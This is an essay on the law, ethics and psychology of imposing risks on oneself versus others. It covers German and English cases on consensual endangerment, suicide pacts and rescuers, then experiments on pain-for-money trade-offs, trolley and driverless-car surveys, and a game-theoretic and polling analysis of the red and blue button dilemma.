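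The trial judge had told the jury that anyone who abandoned the game before the fatal shot would not be guilty. So Marshall could apparently have avoided guilt by leaving after his own turn, even though Britch had already watched him pull the trigger. The instruction makes more sense if the wrong was taking part in a joint game than if it was setting an example.

### Whose foot is on the accelerator

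German lawyers distinguish between helping someone to endanger himself, as Kennedy did, and endangering him with his consent. The driver who is late for dinner endangers his passenger with consent if the passenger knows he takes corners too fast and gets in anyway.

In Germany, it is normally not a crime to help a responsible adult endanger himself. German law doesn't punish suicide, so it generally doesn't punish helping with one either. It would therefore be strange to treat someone more harshly for carelessly helping a man take a risk than for deliberately helping him die. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest ordinary criminal court, relied on this reasoning in 1984 in a case much like Kennedy's. A man had bought the syringes that he and a friend used to inject heroin, and the friend died. The court overturned the man's conviction for negligent killing.

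People who endanger a consenting person have less protection. Killing someone at his earnest request is a crime under section 216 of the German criminal code and carries a sentence of six months to five years. The courts reason that if a man can't authorize someone else to kill him, there must also be a limit to how far he can authorize someone to risk his life.

The courts tell the two situations apart by asking who controls the dangerous act. If the person in danger controls it alone, he endangers himself and others merely help. If someone else controls it, or shares control, that person endangers him. The Federal Court of Justice applied this test in 2008 to an illegal car race. Two cars, travelling side by side at well over 200 kilometres an hour, overtook a third car on a road with only two lanes in their direction. One driver lost control and crashed, killing a passenger who had willingly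 come along for the racing. The court held that the passenger hadn't endangered himself, because once the cars began to overtake, only the drivers could affect what happened. His consent didn't excuse them, because the manoeuvre had put him in concrete danger of death. They were guilty of negligent killing.

The passenger's helplessness is a good reason to treat him differently from a man holding his own syringe. He might have wanted to get out as soon as he saw the third car. But he could have refused to get in, and if he understood what the drivers were going to do, it isn't obvious that he accepted the risk any less than someone who drove in the race. The German legal scholar Claus Roxin argued that the two kinds of case should be treated alike if the person in danger understands the risk as well as the person who creates it and is equally responsible for the decision to go ahead. A 1923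 case supports Roxin. Two travellers insisted on crossing the river Memel in bad weather, although the ferryman had warned them of the danger, and they drowned when the boat capsized. The German supreme court of the time cleared the ferryman, even though he controlled the boat just as the drivers controlled their cars.

Roxin's view is closer to the moral conclusion that accepting a risk from someone else is like running it oneself. The control test is easier to apply, because it is often clearer who was driving than who understood what. The test mostly matters when the danger is extreme, since German courts allow people to consent to smaller risks from others. It would probably have cleared Marshall and Atencio in the Boston case, because Britch alone controlled the gun when it went off.

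### When one of two survives

The same test can decide whether the survivor of a suicide pact is guilty of a crime. In 1963 the Federal Court of Justice considered a young man who had agreed to die with his 16-year-old girlfriend. They sat in a car as it filled with exhaust fumes, and he kept his foot on the accelerator until he lost consciousness. She died and he survived. The court held that he had killed her at her request, rather than merely helped her to die, because she had put herself in his hands and he had controlled the fatal act to the end. The result is harsh, since they had the same plan and she could apparently have opened her door and left. If she had been in the driver's seat, he would presumably have committed no crime.

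In England, the survivor of a suicide pact is guilty of a crime whether he killed the other person or only helped or encouraged the suicide. Suicide itself used to be a crime, so anyone who encouraged it was an accomplice to self-murder, and the survivor of a pact could be convicted of murder even if the other person had killed himself. Under section 4 of the Homicide Act 1957, a survivor who killed the other person as part of a suicide pact is guilty of manslaughter, not murder. The Suicide Act 1961 then abolished the crime of suicide but made it a separate offence to help or encourage another person's suicide, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. If a husband and wife agree to die and he kills her but fails to kill himself, he has committed manslaughter. If she kills herself and he survives his own attempt, he can be guilty at most of assisting or encouraging her suicide.

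The difference isn't always large in practice, since a judge can pass a short sentence for manslaughter, though the maximum is life imprisonment. The distinction between manslaughter and murder matters more, because murder carries a mandatory life sentence. To be convicted of manslaughter rather than murder, the survivor has to prove that the two had agreed that both should die, and that he had a "settled intention" of dying himself when he killed, so a man who kills his wife after only pretending to join a pact is guilty of murder.

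His intention to die is better understood as evidence of his motive and state of mind than as a justification for killing. Someone who meant to die as well was less likely to be acting for an inheritance or to be rid of a burden, and he was probably in despair himself. These are good reasons to blame him less. His wife's consent alone can't be the reason, because a doctor in England who kills a patient at the patient's request commits murder, however clearly the patient was thinking. Nor does being willing to suffer a harm normally entitle anyone to inflict it on another person. His intention to die also doesn't show that his wife's consent was sound, since in some pacts one person has done most of the deciding for both.

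### Danger invites rescue

A person who takes a risk without anyone's help can still endanger others if they are likely to try to rescue him. The main cases on this are civil negligence claims, in which an injured person sues for damages. Someone who freely accepts a risk often can't recover damages if it harms him. A rescuer's claim therefore looks weak at first, because he knew of the danger and went anyway.

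Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected this argument for New York's highest court in *Wagner v International Railway* (1921). Wagner and his cousin were riding on a crowded railway car whose conductor had left the doors open. The car lurched round a bend and threw the cousin out near a bridge. When it stopped, Wagner walked back more than 400 feet along a high trestle in the dark to look for him. He found his cousin's hat, missed his footing and fell. The railway argued that its responsibility ended once a rescuer stopped acting on instinct. Cardozo answered that the law makes no distinction between a rescuer who doesn't notice the danger and "one who counts the cost". He wrote that "danger invites rescue", and that a wrong that puts someone's life in danger is also a wrong to the person who tries to save him. The court ordered a new trial, at which a jury could still consider whether Wagner had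 been foolish to walk along the trestle.

Wagner's decision was about as free and deliberate as that of Kennedy's customer, yet it didn't break the chain of causation. This is partly because civil courts hold people responsible for more than criminal courts do. The rescuer's reason for acting also matters. In *Kennedy*, Lord Bingham quoted a passage by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré about a second person who intervenes freely and "intends to exploit the situation created by the first". A rescuer instead responds to a need that somebody else created, and even if he has no duty to go, he may feel that he can't decently stay behind.

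The railway had endangered Wagner's cousin, but the same reasoning applies when a man endangers himself, as the English judge Mr Justice Barry said in *Baker v T. E. Hopkins* (1958). Barry thought that nobody owes others a duty to keep himself safe, but that a man who carelessly gets into a danger that invites rescue is liable to a rescuer he should have foreseen. In *Harrison v British Railways Board* (1981), a man tried to board a moving train, and the guard was hurt while trying to pull him in. The man had to compensate the guard, but the judge reduced the damages by a fifth because the guard should have used the emergency brake. A New York court had gone further in *Talbert v Talbert* (1960), allowing a son to sue his father for an injury the son suffered while saving him from a suicide attempt.

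These rulings fill a gap in the usual picture of the climber. Suppose that he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bad fall, and that fetching him off the loose rock would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one of the mountain rescuers. By going up, he also creates a 1 in a million risk of a rescuer's death. This is small beside the risk to himself, and he wouldn't be liable if he had climbed with reasonable care. But if he ignored a clear warning in the guidebook, it is no answer to an injured rescuer that the climber had only his own neck in mind. The rescuers' having volunteered doesn't settle the matter either. They agreed to go out when people need them, which isn't the same as agreeing that people may be careless about needing them. (Many American states nevertheless stop professional firefighters from suing over the ordinary dangers of their work.)

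English courts have limited this kind of liability. In *Greatorex v Greatorex* (2000), a young man who had been drinking crashed his car and was badly hurt. His father, a fire officer, was called to the scene and developed post-traumatic stress disorder after seeing him. The judge held that the son owed his father no duty to avoid causing him psychiatric illness by injuring himself, reasoning that such a duty would restrict people's freedom over their own lives too much and encourage families to sue each other. These concerns are sensible, because almost anyone who takes a serious risk has somebody who would be devastated by his death, but they have little to do with how badly the other person is hurt. The father's illness could easily have been worse than the cuts and bruises for which an ordinary rescuer may sue.

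## Do people weigh harm to others more heavily than harm to themselves?

Moral philosophers often appeal to what most people think. Psychologists have tested some of these claims, some by asking people what is morally acceptable, some by asking what they would do, and a few by watching what people do when somebody will really get hurt. Results can differ a lot between these methods. Swann, Gómez and colleagues (2014), in *Contemplating the Ultimate Sacrifice*, observe that most people see virtue in sacrificing oneself to save others, but few endorse doing it.

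### The price of a shock

In 2014 the psychologist Molly Crockett and her colleagues published an experiment in which people traded money against pain from electric shocks. According to the University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, they randomly assigned 160 adults to be "deciders" or "receivers" and paired them anonymously. The researchers adjusted the shocks to each person's pain threshold, so that the shocks were mildly painful but bearable. Each decider sat alone and made 150 to 160 choices, such as between 7 shocks for £10 and 10 shocks for £15. The decider always got the money, but the shocks were for the decider in half the choices and for the receiver in the other half. Deciders knew that their choices would stay secret and that the researchers would carry out one of those choices at the end.

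On average, deciders gave up 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p per shock to spare the receiver. They wanted 30p for each extra shock to themselves and 50p for each extra shock to the receiver. So they put a higher price on a stranger's pain than on their own, which neither pure selfishness nor a moderate concern for others would predict.

The prices were low, however. In the example above, the larger offer pays £5 for three more shocks, but someone with average prices would have wanted only £1.50 to let the receiver suffer them. The average decider was willing to hurt a stranger for money, but charged more for it than for hurting himself. These people were not unusually generous in other ways, since they gave only about 20% of their winnings to charity.

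Crockett and her colleagues explained the difference partly by uncertainty. *Uncertainty about the impact of social decisions increases prosocial behavior* (Kappes, Nussberger and colleagues, 2018) quotes a participant who said "I knew what I could handle" but was less sure about the other person and didn't want to be cruel. The researchers had told deciders that the receiver's shocks matched the receiver's own threshold, but deciders couldn't feel the receiver's pain to check. The other part of the explanation is that people may feel responsible for hurting someone else in a way that they don't for hurting themselves. Deciders also hesitated longer over choices that would hurt the receiver, and the most altruistic took longest. Crockett thought this might mean that they were making moral calculations.

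Consent could also explain the difference. A decider who picks ten shocks for himself has agreed to them and gets the £15. The receiver agreed to take part in the experiment, but he has no say in the choice and gains nothing from it.

### Where the difference disappears

Several later experiments have repeated Crockett's result. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* describes an online version with imaginary shocks. Participants chose less money and fewer shocks 46% of the time when the shocks were for a stranger, and 37% of the time when the shocks were for themselves.

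In *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017) offered 63 participants money in exchange for real shocks. Either the participant or another person would get the money, and either could take the shocks. As Crockett had found, participants accepted fewer offers when they would profit from someone else's shocks than when they would both take the shocks and get the money. But they accepted the fewest in an added condition, where they would take the shocks and the other person would get the money. Participants' willingness to give up money to spare the other person didn't predict their willingness to take shocks for that person's profit.

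Volz and colleagues call people "egoistically biased altruists". The bias may be less selfish than it sounds, because their participants behaved roughly as if they believed the common-sense moral view that people must not hurt a stranger for profit but don't have to accept electric shocks so that a stranger can have extra money.

The experiment also tests the British Psychological Society's explanation of Crockett's result, which is that people dislike benefiting from another person's suffering. If that were the main reason, people should accept more offers when the person who gets the shocks also gets the money. Volz and colleagues found no significant difference, although with 63 participants they could have missed a modest one.

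The effect also depends on whether people stand to gain or lose money. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, had 80 people choose between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer shocks. When they stood to gain money, participants chose the less painful option more often for a stranger than for themselves. When they were choosing how much money to lose, this difference disappeared. In a second study, 46 people showed the same pattern after taking a placebo, but after taking oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, they chose the less painful option more often for the stranger even when they stood to lose money. After taking oxytocin, they were also more likely to see the task as harming others.

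This suggests that people are stricter about hurting someone to get richer than about hurting someone to avoid getting poorer. The participants apparently distinguished profiting from protecting what they had, which Samuel Scheffler's personal prerogative doesn't do by itself. But their distinction differs from the one most philosophers make, since giving a stranger more shocks to avoid a loss is still doing harm.

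These experiments asked people to weigh money against a shock to themselves or to a stranger. None asked them to choose directly between taking a shock and having a stranger take the same one. So someone who would pay 40p to spare a stranger a shock and 20p to spare himself might still not volunteer to take the stranger's place.

The sums in the shock experiments were also small. Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021), in *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, asked people how much of a lottery prize they would give to charity if they won. Many promised all of a €5 prize, but this stopped when the prize was €1,000, although people still promised about 20% on average. The study measured donations, so it doesn't show how higher stakes would change the price people put on a shock, but it is a reason not to assume that they would be as considerate if sparing a stranger cost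 them a month's wages.

Another limit matters more for the ethics of risk. Kappes and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about how badly a harm will affect someone from uncertainty about whether it will happen. In their first study, 833 people chose between a selfish and a generous division of money with a stranger. Some were told that the stranger was poor, some that he was rich, and some that he could be either. The last group was about as generous as those who knew he was poor, so they seem to have been generous in case he was poor.

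Uncertainty about whether the selfish option would hurt the stranger had the opposite effect. In that version, a virtual coin toss determined whether it would, and participants could see the result for free before choosing. Far fewer people checked the result and then chose generously than chose generously when they knew the selfish option's effect from the start.

In Crockett's experiment, by contrast, deciders knew that the shocks would follow if the researchers carried out their choices. The driver who is late for dinner doesn't know whether he will hit anyone, and at odds of 1 in 1,000 he can easily tell himself that he won't. People may therefore take more care to avoid a stranger's pain than their own when the pain is certain, but still be careless about imposing risks on others.

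### A track for oneself

Most people agree with philosophers' traditional verdicts on the trolley cases. Di Nucci reports that in Marc Hauser's online Moral Sense Test, about 90% of people thought it permissible for a bystander to turn the trolley onto one workman, and about 10% thought it permissible to push the heavy man off the footbridge. A BBC survey found smaller majorities, with 77% for turning the trolley and 73% against pushing the man.

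In 2011 Hauser and Bryce Huebner tested Judith Thomson's version of the trolley case, which adds a third track where the bystander himself is standing. They asked some people what a character called Jesse should do, and others what "you" should do. Di Nucci later gave people the "you" version either before or after the ordinary case with one side track. The percentages for his study leave out the few people who didn't answer.

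| Study | Turn it onto the workman | Turn it onto oneself | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huebner and Hauser, "Jesse" | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| Huebner and Hauser, "you" | 48% | 34% | 18% |
| Di Nucci, three tracks first | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| Di Nucci, ordinary case first | 36% | 31% | 33% |

Thomson expected people to agree that a bystander who could turn the trolley onto himself may not turn it onto the workman. Between a third and a half of the people in each group said that he should turn it onto the workman, so she was wrong to expect general agreement. But over half of each group chose something else, and in Huebner and Hauser's study a surprisingly large share said they would die for five strangers.

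But Thomson's argument was about the ordinary case, and Di Nucci rightly says that Huebner and Hauser should have asked about that too. In his survey of 152 people, 67% of those who saw the ordinary case first said they would turn the trolley onto the workman. As Thomson predicted, the share was lower among those who had just considered the third track, at 39%.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. Di Nucci gave a third group a case with a stranger on each side track, so participants could not choose to sacrifice themselves. Afterwards, 56% of this group would turn the trolley in the ordinary case. He concedes in a footnote that the difference between 56% and 39% is not statistically significant, so any puzzle with three tracks might have had some of the same effect. Participants may also have wanted to be consistent. Of those who saw the three tracks first, 26 turned the trolley onto the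 workman in that case and 29 did so in the ordinary case, so the net change in their answers about the workman was small.

Both surveys also asked what the bystander should do, while Thomson was arguing about what he may do. A respondent who thinks the bystander may either turn the trolley or leave it alone still has to pick one.

In the first study of *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues, 2015), 122 students in India and the United States rated how far they approved of each act, from 1 to 6. In cases like the switch, sacrificing oneself and sacrificing someone else got nearly the same ratings, 3.87 and 3.98. In cases like the footbridge, jumping scored 3.78 and pushing another person scored 3.31. People therefore seem to have an extra objection to the footbridge only when the victim is someone else, which is what we would expect if they object because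 pushing a man violates his rights.

Participants in a second study, most of them Iranian students, rated sacrifices on a scale from −3 to 3. On average, they gave sacrificing oneself 0.82, a stranger −0.14, and a close relative −0.67. Losing a child would be worse for many parents than dying, so if people admired sacrifices only for how much the person making them loses, they should have rated sacrificing a close relative highly. They seem to have thought that the person had no right to give up a relative's life.

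In two studies, with 198 Germans and 273 Americans, Bahník, Efendic and Vranka (2021), in *Sacrificing Oneself or Another*, found that people were more likely to call it wrong to sacrifice another person than to sacrifice themselves. But when participants were asked whether they should make the sacrifice, their answers did not depend on who would die. In one of the cases, a damaged submarine's crew will suffocate unless someone releases a hatch, which will crush either the participant or a crewmate.

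In a third study, 1,578 Czech university applicants read the submarine case. On average, they were slightly more willing to approve of crushing the crewmate than of crushing themselves. They agreed more strongly that they should not sacrifice themselves than that they should not sacrifice him. They rated sacrificing him as more wrong than sacrificing themselves, but this difference was not statistically significant.

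Bahník and colleagues describe these results as biases in favour of oneself or of others, but someone can consistently think that he may die for the crew and that he doesn't have to. *Sidetracked by trolleys* makes a related point, that self-interest can openly influence a moral judgement because common-sense morality often lets people refuse great sacrifices. That permission can't justify thinking that one should crush the crewmate when one wouldn't crush oneself. Thomson and Frances Kamm disagreed about choices like that.

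### Gambling on someone else's behalf

Psychologists have also studied whether people take more or less risk for others than for themselves. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 78 results from 49 studies, with 7,576 participants, and found no overall difference. A larger 2020 review by Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu found that people take slightly more risk for others than for themselves.

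The results vary with the kind of decision, which the averages don't show. Batteux and colleagues found that people took more medical risks for themselves than for others, but fewer risks in personal relationships. With money, they took fewer risks for themselves than for others when they could gain and more when they could lose. This may be because people feel hope and fear more strongly about their own money than about anyone else's. *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* reports findings that fit this explanation. When real people would receive the outcomes, cautious participants took more risks for a stranger than for themselves and bold participants took fewer, but neither group chose differently for a friend.

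How people learn the odds also seems to matter. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, found that when people had learned the odds from experience, they were more cautious with a stranger's possible gains than with their own. There was no difference when people were given a plain description of the odds.

We can learn little about the speeding driver from these studies. In most of them, one person chooses a gamble for another, who gets both the winnings and the losses, much as a surgeon or a financial adviser does. The speeding driver gets the benefit, dinner on time, while the pedestrian bears the danger. A person could take the same risks for a client as for himself and still think it outrageous to endanger the client for his own convenience.

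### A car that would kill its owner

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan asked whether a driverless car should sacrifice its passenger to save pedestrians. In a survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, average approval was 23%, and it rose with the number of lives saved. People still tended to approve of the sacrifice when they imagined themselves in the car with a relative. But they were reluctant to buy such a car and preferred one that would protect them.

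The researchers called this a social dilemma, because everyone is tempted to ride in a protective car while benefiting from other people's self-sacrificing ones. Suppose an accident involves one passenger and ten pedestrians, and a person is equally likely to be any of the eleven. His chance of dying is 10 in 11 if cars protect their passengers and 1 in 11 if they sacrifice them, so he has good reason to want everyone else to own self-sacrificing cars. But his own car can kill him only when he is its passenger, so a protective one is safer for him whatever other people do.

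Selfishness may not fully explain why people prefer cars that protect their passengers. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that, in the survey, people who imagined themselves alone in the car still slightly preferred the car that would minimize deaths. They preferred the protective car when they imagined a colleague or relative riding with them. Since most cars carry only the driver, the conflict may be less common than the original paper suggests. The result also fits what Sachdeva and colleagues found about relatives. A father who buys a self-sacrificing car for family trips risks his children's lives as well as his own.

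Virtual reality makes the choice more vivid. The virtual driving study *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) concluded that drivers mostly try to save the larger number. But drivers in a simulator know they won't be hurt, so their choices are still closer to statements about what they would do than to sacrifices.

### From what people choose to what is right

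People don't always think that what they would do is right. Bahník and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Sébastien Tassy and colleagues in which people were more willing to say they would sacrifice someone to save others than to say that doing so was acceptable. In *What we say and what we do* (2012), Oriel FeldmanHall and her colleagues had people choose between keeping money and sparing someone else pain, either for real or in imagination. As the researchers expected, the money was more tempting when it was real. Surveys about grenades and trolleys can't be checked against real choices in this way, and Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) suspect that most such cases are too unlike everyday life, and too hard to take seriously, to reveal much about how people make moral decisions.

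Surveys can still show that philosophers are wrong when they say "everyone" agrees with them, or that an opinion is unstable. If people's view of the bystander depends on which puzzle they read just before, it is weak evidence for any theory, including Thomson's. The difference between jumping and pushing is better evidence, because Sachdeva and colleagues found it among students in three countries. But the difference disappeared when they described the act from a third person's point of view instead of the participant's, which is a difficulty for the view that it reflects a general principle about self-sacrifice.

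A stable opinion can still be mistaken, and it matters why people hold it. If the deciders in Crockett's experiment paid more to spare a stranger only because they weren't sure how much he would suffer, they may not have thought his pain mattered more than their own. A utilitarian who knew his own tolerance for pain but not the stranger's might be just as careful. If they paid more because the stranger hadn't agreed to the shocks, their choices would support the view that consent explains why people treat harm to others differently from harm to themselves. An experiment could separate these explanations by letting the receiver say beforehand that he didn't mind the shocks, or by letting him set the price.

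## How does the red and blue button dilemma work, and what do people choose?

In the red and blue button dilemma, everyone in the world presses either a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who press red live. The danger depends on everyone's choices, unlike in the shock experiments, where one person's choice determined who got hurt.

The puzzle existed before Tim Urban made it famous. Know Your Meme's *Red Button or Blue Button Question* traces it to a Reddit poll of 20 April 2023, in which about 2,600 people chose blue and 1,100 chose red. That August, a user of X posted a version with pills instead of buttons, which she credited to her 12-year-old. In her version, only the people who answered the poll were at risk. The poll drew 68,774 votes, 64.9% of them for blue. In Urban's version, posted on 24 April 2026, everyone in the world was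 at risk. His post got over 22 million views in three days, and 57.9% of more than 95,500 votes were for blue. The YouTuber MrBeast then asked his own followers and, according to Pirate Wires, got nearly the same result.

Many people on both sides thought the answer was obvious. Soave (2026), in *You Should Press the Red Button, Never the Blue Button*, called red the obvious choice. *Sawtooth Problems*, an essay about the puzzle, observes that everyone feels sure of their own answer and is baffled that others disagree.

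### Who lives and who dies

Suppose that 2n + 1 people each have to press a button. The number is odd so that there can't be a tie, a case Urban's rules didn't cover. If you are one of these people, the effect of your press depends on how many of the other 2n press blue.

| Others who press blue | If you press red | If you press blue |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than n | You live, and they die | You die, and so do they |
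| Exactly n | You live, and they die | Everyone lives |
| More than n | Everyone lives | Everyone lives |

If you press red, you live whatever the others do. If you press blue, you die if fewer than n others also press blue. In game theory, red weakly dominates blue for someone who cares only about surviving, because it is never worse for them and sometimes better. Kunnas points out in *The Egregore's Button* that this is true even when your vote is pivotal. If exactly n others press blue, your vote decides whether they live, but you live either way.

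This makes the puzzle look like the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners can each betray the other or keep quiet. Each gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both get longer sentences than if both had kept quiet. Pressing red is like betrayal in that it is the safest choice for each person, but it harms nobody if everyone does it. All 2n + 1 people would live, just as they would if they all pressed blue. Completely selfish people who never made mistakes would therefore all survive.

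The stag hunt, another standard game, is a closer match. In the version in *The Stag Hunt*, two hunters get 4 points each if both hunt a stag and 1 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, he gets nothing and the other gets 2. Each does best by doing what the other does, so hunting the stag makes sense only if you trust your partner to do the same. Pressing blue also depends on trust, but it lacks the stag hunt's extra reward for cooperating, because a blue majority achieves nothing that universal red wouldn't.

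A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. The button dilemma has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, everyone presses red, and anyone who switched to blue would die without saving anyone. In the other, more than half press blue, and nobody could make themselves safer by switching. It isn't an equilibrium if some people press blue but too few, because each of them would have done better to press red. Everyone lives in both kinds of equilibrium, so both are also Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody could be better off without making someone else worse off. Open Forum's *Them or us?*, however, links red with the Nash equilibrium and blue with the Pareto-optimal outcome.

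Aiming for a blue majority tolerates mistakes better than aiming for everyone to press red. If 60% of people press blue, millions more can press red by accident and nobody dies. If everyone is supposed to press red, each person who presses blue by accident dies. For example, if 600 million children are too young to understand the choice and half of them press blue, 300 million will die when everyone else presses red.

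However, trying to save these children could lead to many more deaths. A contributor to *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 14, 2023* (2023), a thread on the forum The Motte, argued that the results to fear most are those in which 10% to 50% of people press blue. In a world of 8 billion people, about 320 million die if 4% press blue, and 3.9 billion die if 49% do. Each additional person who presses blue adds one death until more than half of people press blue, at which point nobody dies.

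### One vote among eight billion

Kreuder calls it a "near statistical impossibility" that any one person's vote will make a difference, but adds that the huge number of lives at stake may make up for the low odds.

The simplest example has three people, including you. If one of the other two presses blue and the other presses red, your pressing blue saves a life. If both press red, pressing blue kills you. If both press blue, your choice makes no difference. If you think these three possibilities are equally likely, then pressing blue gives you a 1 in 3 chance of saving one person and a 1 in 3 chance of dying.

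With 2n + 1 people, let B be the number of others who press blue. Pressing blue saves n others if B is exactly n, and kills you if B is less than n, so:

- Expected number of others saved = n × P(B = n)
- Your own risk of death = P(B < n)

If every value of B from 0 to 2n is equally likely, each has a probability of 1/(2n + 1). If B is exactly n, pressing blue saves n people. If B is any of the n values below that, you die if you press blue. The expected number of others saved and your own risk of death are therefore both n/(2n + 1), which is about one half in a large group. If you had no idea what others would do and cared about each stranger's life exactly as much as your own, you would have no reason to prefer either button.

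Most people have some idea of how many others will press blue, though. Suppose you expect about 60% to do so, and your uncertainty follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Your chance of casting the pivotal vote among 8 billion people is then about 1 in 3.3 billion. A pivotal vote for blue would save 4 billion people, so pressing blue saves about 1.2 people on average. The size of the population makes almost no difference, because doubling it halves the chance of a pivotal vote but doubles the number of people that vote would save.

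| Expected blue share | Others saved, on average | Your risk of death | Others saved per unit of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.27 | 98% | 0.28 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 84% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 16% | 7.6 |
| 70% | 0.27 | 2% | 12 |

The last column shows the average number of others you would save by pressing blue, divided by your chance of dying. Someone who valued his own life the same as a stranger's would press blue if he expected a blue share above about 37%, even though he would probably die at a share that low. If he expected 30%, he would press red, because pressing blue would almost certainly kill him without saving anyone. At 60%, a person would have to value his own life nearly eight times as much as a stranger's for red to be the better choice.

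How sure he is also matters. If he expects 40% to press blue, with a standard deviation of only 3 points, pressing blue will save about 0.03 people on average, and he will almost certainly die. If he expects 60% and is equally sure, he will save the same number on average, but his risk of death is only about 1 in 2,300. His vote can't matter only if he is practically certain which side will win, and it would be odd to be that certain because nobody has ever held such a vote.

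These figures treat everyone else's choice as independent of yours. Some people who favour blue argue that others who think as you do will choose as you do, so you are in effect deciding for all of them. If 45% of people will press blue anyway and another 10% will reason exactly as you do, this supports pressing blue, because together you would save the 45%. But if only 30% will press blue anyway, pressing blue kills the whole 10%. *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 14, 2023* includes a similar reply that anyone who claims credit for a blue victory on these grounds must also accept blame if 49% press blue and die.

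### What people say they would press

Between 1 and 5 May 2026, YouGov put Urban's question to 1,112 American adults, a more representative group than his followers. It asked half of them about red and blue buttons and the other half about purple and yellow ones, with yellow replacing blue. It varied the colours to check whether they mattered, since red is the Republicans' colour and blue the Democrats'.

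| | Blue | Red | Not sure | Yellow | Purple | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 64% | 19% | 17% | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Democrats | 75% | 13% | 12% | 73% | 17% | 10% |
| Independents | 66% | 14% | 20% | 52% | 25% | 22% |
| Republicans | 49% | 32% | 18% | 63% | 29% | 8% |

Overall, the colours made little difference. They seem to have mattered more to Republicans, 49% of whom chose blue and 63% yellow. Most of that difference came from fewer Republicans saying they weren't sure when the buttons were purple and yellow. They were almost as likely to choose purple as red, so there is little evidence that they avoided blue because it is the Democrats' colour. Independents differed by just as much in the opposite direction, which party colours can't easily explain. Each of these groups had only about 150 to 200 people, so each percentage could be off by about 10 points, and both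 differences may be largely chance.

The same caution applies to differences between other groups. With the original colours, 74% of graduates and 58% of people without a degree chose blue. With yellow, the figures were 64% and 61%. Women were 9 points more likely than men to choose blue, but only 2 points more likely to choose yellow.

Excluding people who weren't sure, 77% of YouGov's respondents picked blue, compared with 58% in Urban's poll, which anyone on X could answer and which had no "not sure" option. People who choose to answer a puzzle online may be unusually interested in game theory or in arguing. A contributor to *Friday Fun Thread for May 1, 2026* (2026), also on The Motte, suspected that Urban had helped blue by announcing partway through the vote that blue's voters were "hanging on by a thread". Another self-selected group voted for red by 90 to 10 in 2023, according to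 the post that started the longer Motte discussion.

None of these people thought they might die. A reply quoted in that post attributed blue's success to "cost-free signaling", meaning that people chose blue to look good when they risked nothing. This can't be the whole explanation, because neither YouGov nor X publishes how each person voted. But people may also want to think well of themselves, and risking an imaginary death is an easy way to do that. Earlier research also gives some reason to doubt that people would choose the same way if the danger were real, since people find money more tempting when they can really keep it.

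A writer known as Aella added a real penalty to the dilemma on her small social media site, Glosso. She picked a tenth of the users at random and had them choose red or blue. Those who chose blue would permanently lose their accounts if fewer than half chose it. Pirate Wires reports that blue won by a similar margin. This is better evidence than an ordinary poll, but losing an account on a small website is far less serious than dying.

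In a real vote, fear might push people towards red, but worry about their families might push them towards blue. One contributor to the Motte thread first thought the answer was obviously red. Then he remembered that his sister believes her husband is colour-blind, although the husband denies it. She might press blue in case her husband did so by mistake, he might press blue because he knew she was worried, and their mother would certainly press blue to save her daughter.

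*Red vs blue*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that we can't tell how others will choose from the question alone. This explains much of the anger on both sides. Two people could care equally about strangers and still press different buttons because they expect different blue shares. Someone who trusts the polls and expects a 60% blue share thinks he is being asked to accept a 16% risk to save more than one person on average. Someone who thinks real danger would cut the share to 30% sees pressing blue as a nearly pointless death.

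### Blenders, life vests and a button marked KILL

Many people change their minds when they hear the same puzzle in different words. Pirate Wires gives a version in which pressing red does nothing and pressing blue kills you unless more than half of people press it. The rules are the same, but this wording makes blue sound like a danger that everyone can avoid.

*ten variations on red pill blue pill*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes an even starker version. A room-sized blender kills everyone who steps into it, but if at least half of people step in, it jams and they all survive. Hardly anyone wants to step in. In another version, from the Motte thread, a plane has crashed into the sea and every passenger has a life vest. Someone says that if more than half of them turn their vests into a raft, it will save anyone without a vest. Since everyone already has a vest, taking one off seems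 mad.

These stories make red seem obviously right, but a different story can just as easily make blue seem obviously right. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagined a mad scientist who makes each of his prisoners press a button marked "KILL" or one marked "PEACE". Each press of "KILL" adds one to a counter and prints a sticker. If the counter reaches half the number of prisoners, the scientist takes an axe and murders everyone without a sticker. Most people would surely want to press "PEACE", which is the blue button. "KILL" is the red button, because anyone who presses it is safe and nobody dies if everyone does.

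The parable in *Red vs blue* is harder to judge. Some hotheads in a clan are going to attack an old enemy, and they will die if they go alone. If more than half the clan marches with them, the enemy will run away and nobody will be hurt. Everyone has to decide the night before, without knowing what the others will do. It would have been wise to talk the hotheads out of it, but it is too late. A person might sensibly stay at home, or go because he can't bear to let his cousin march without him.

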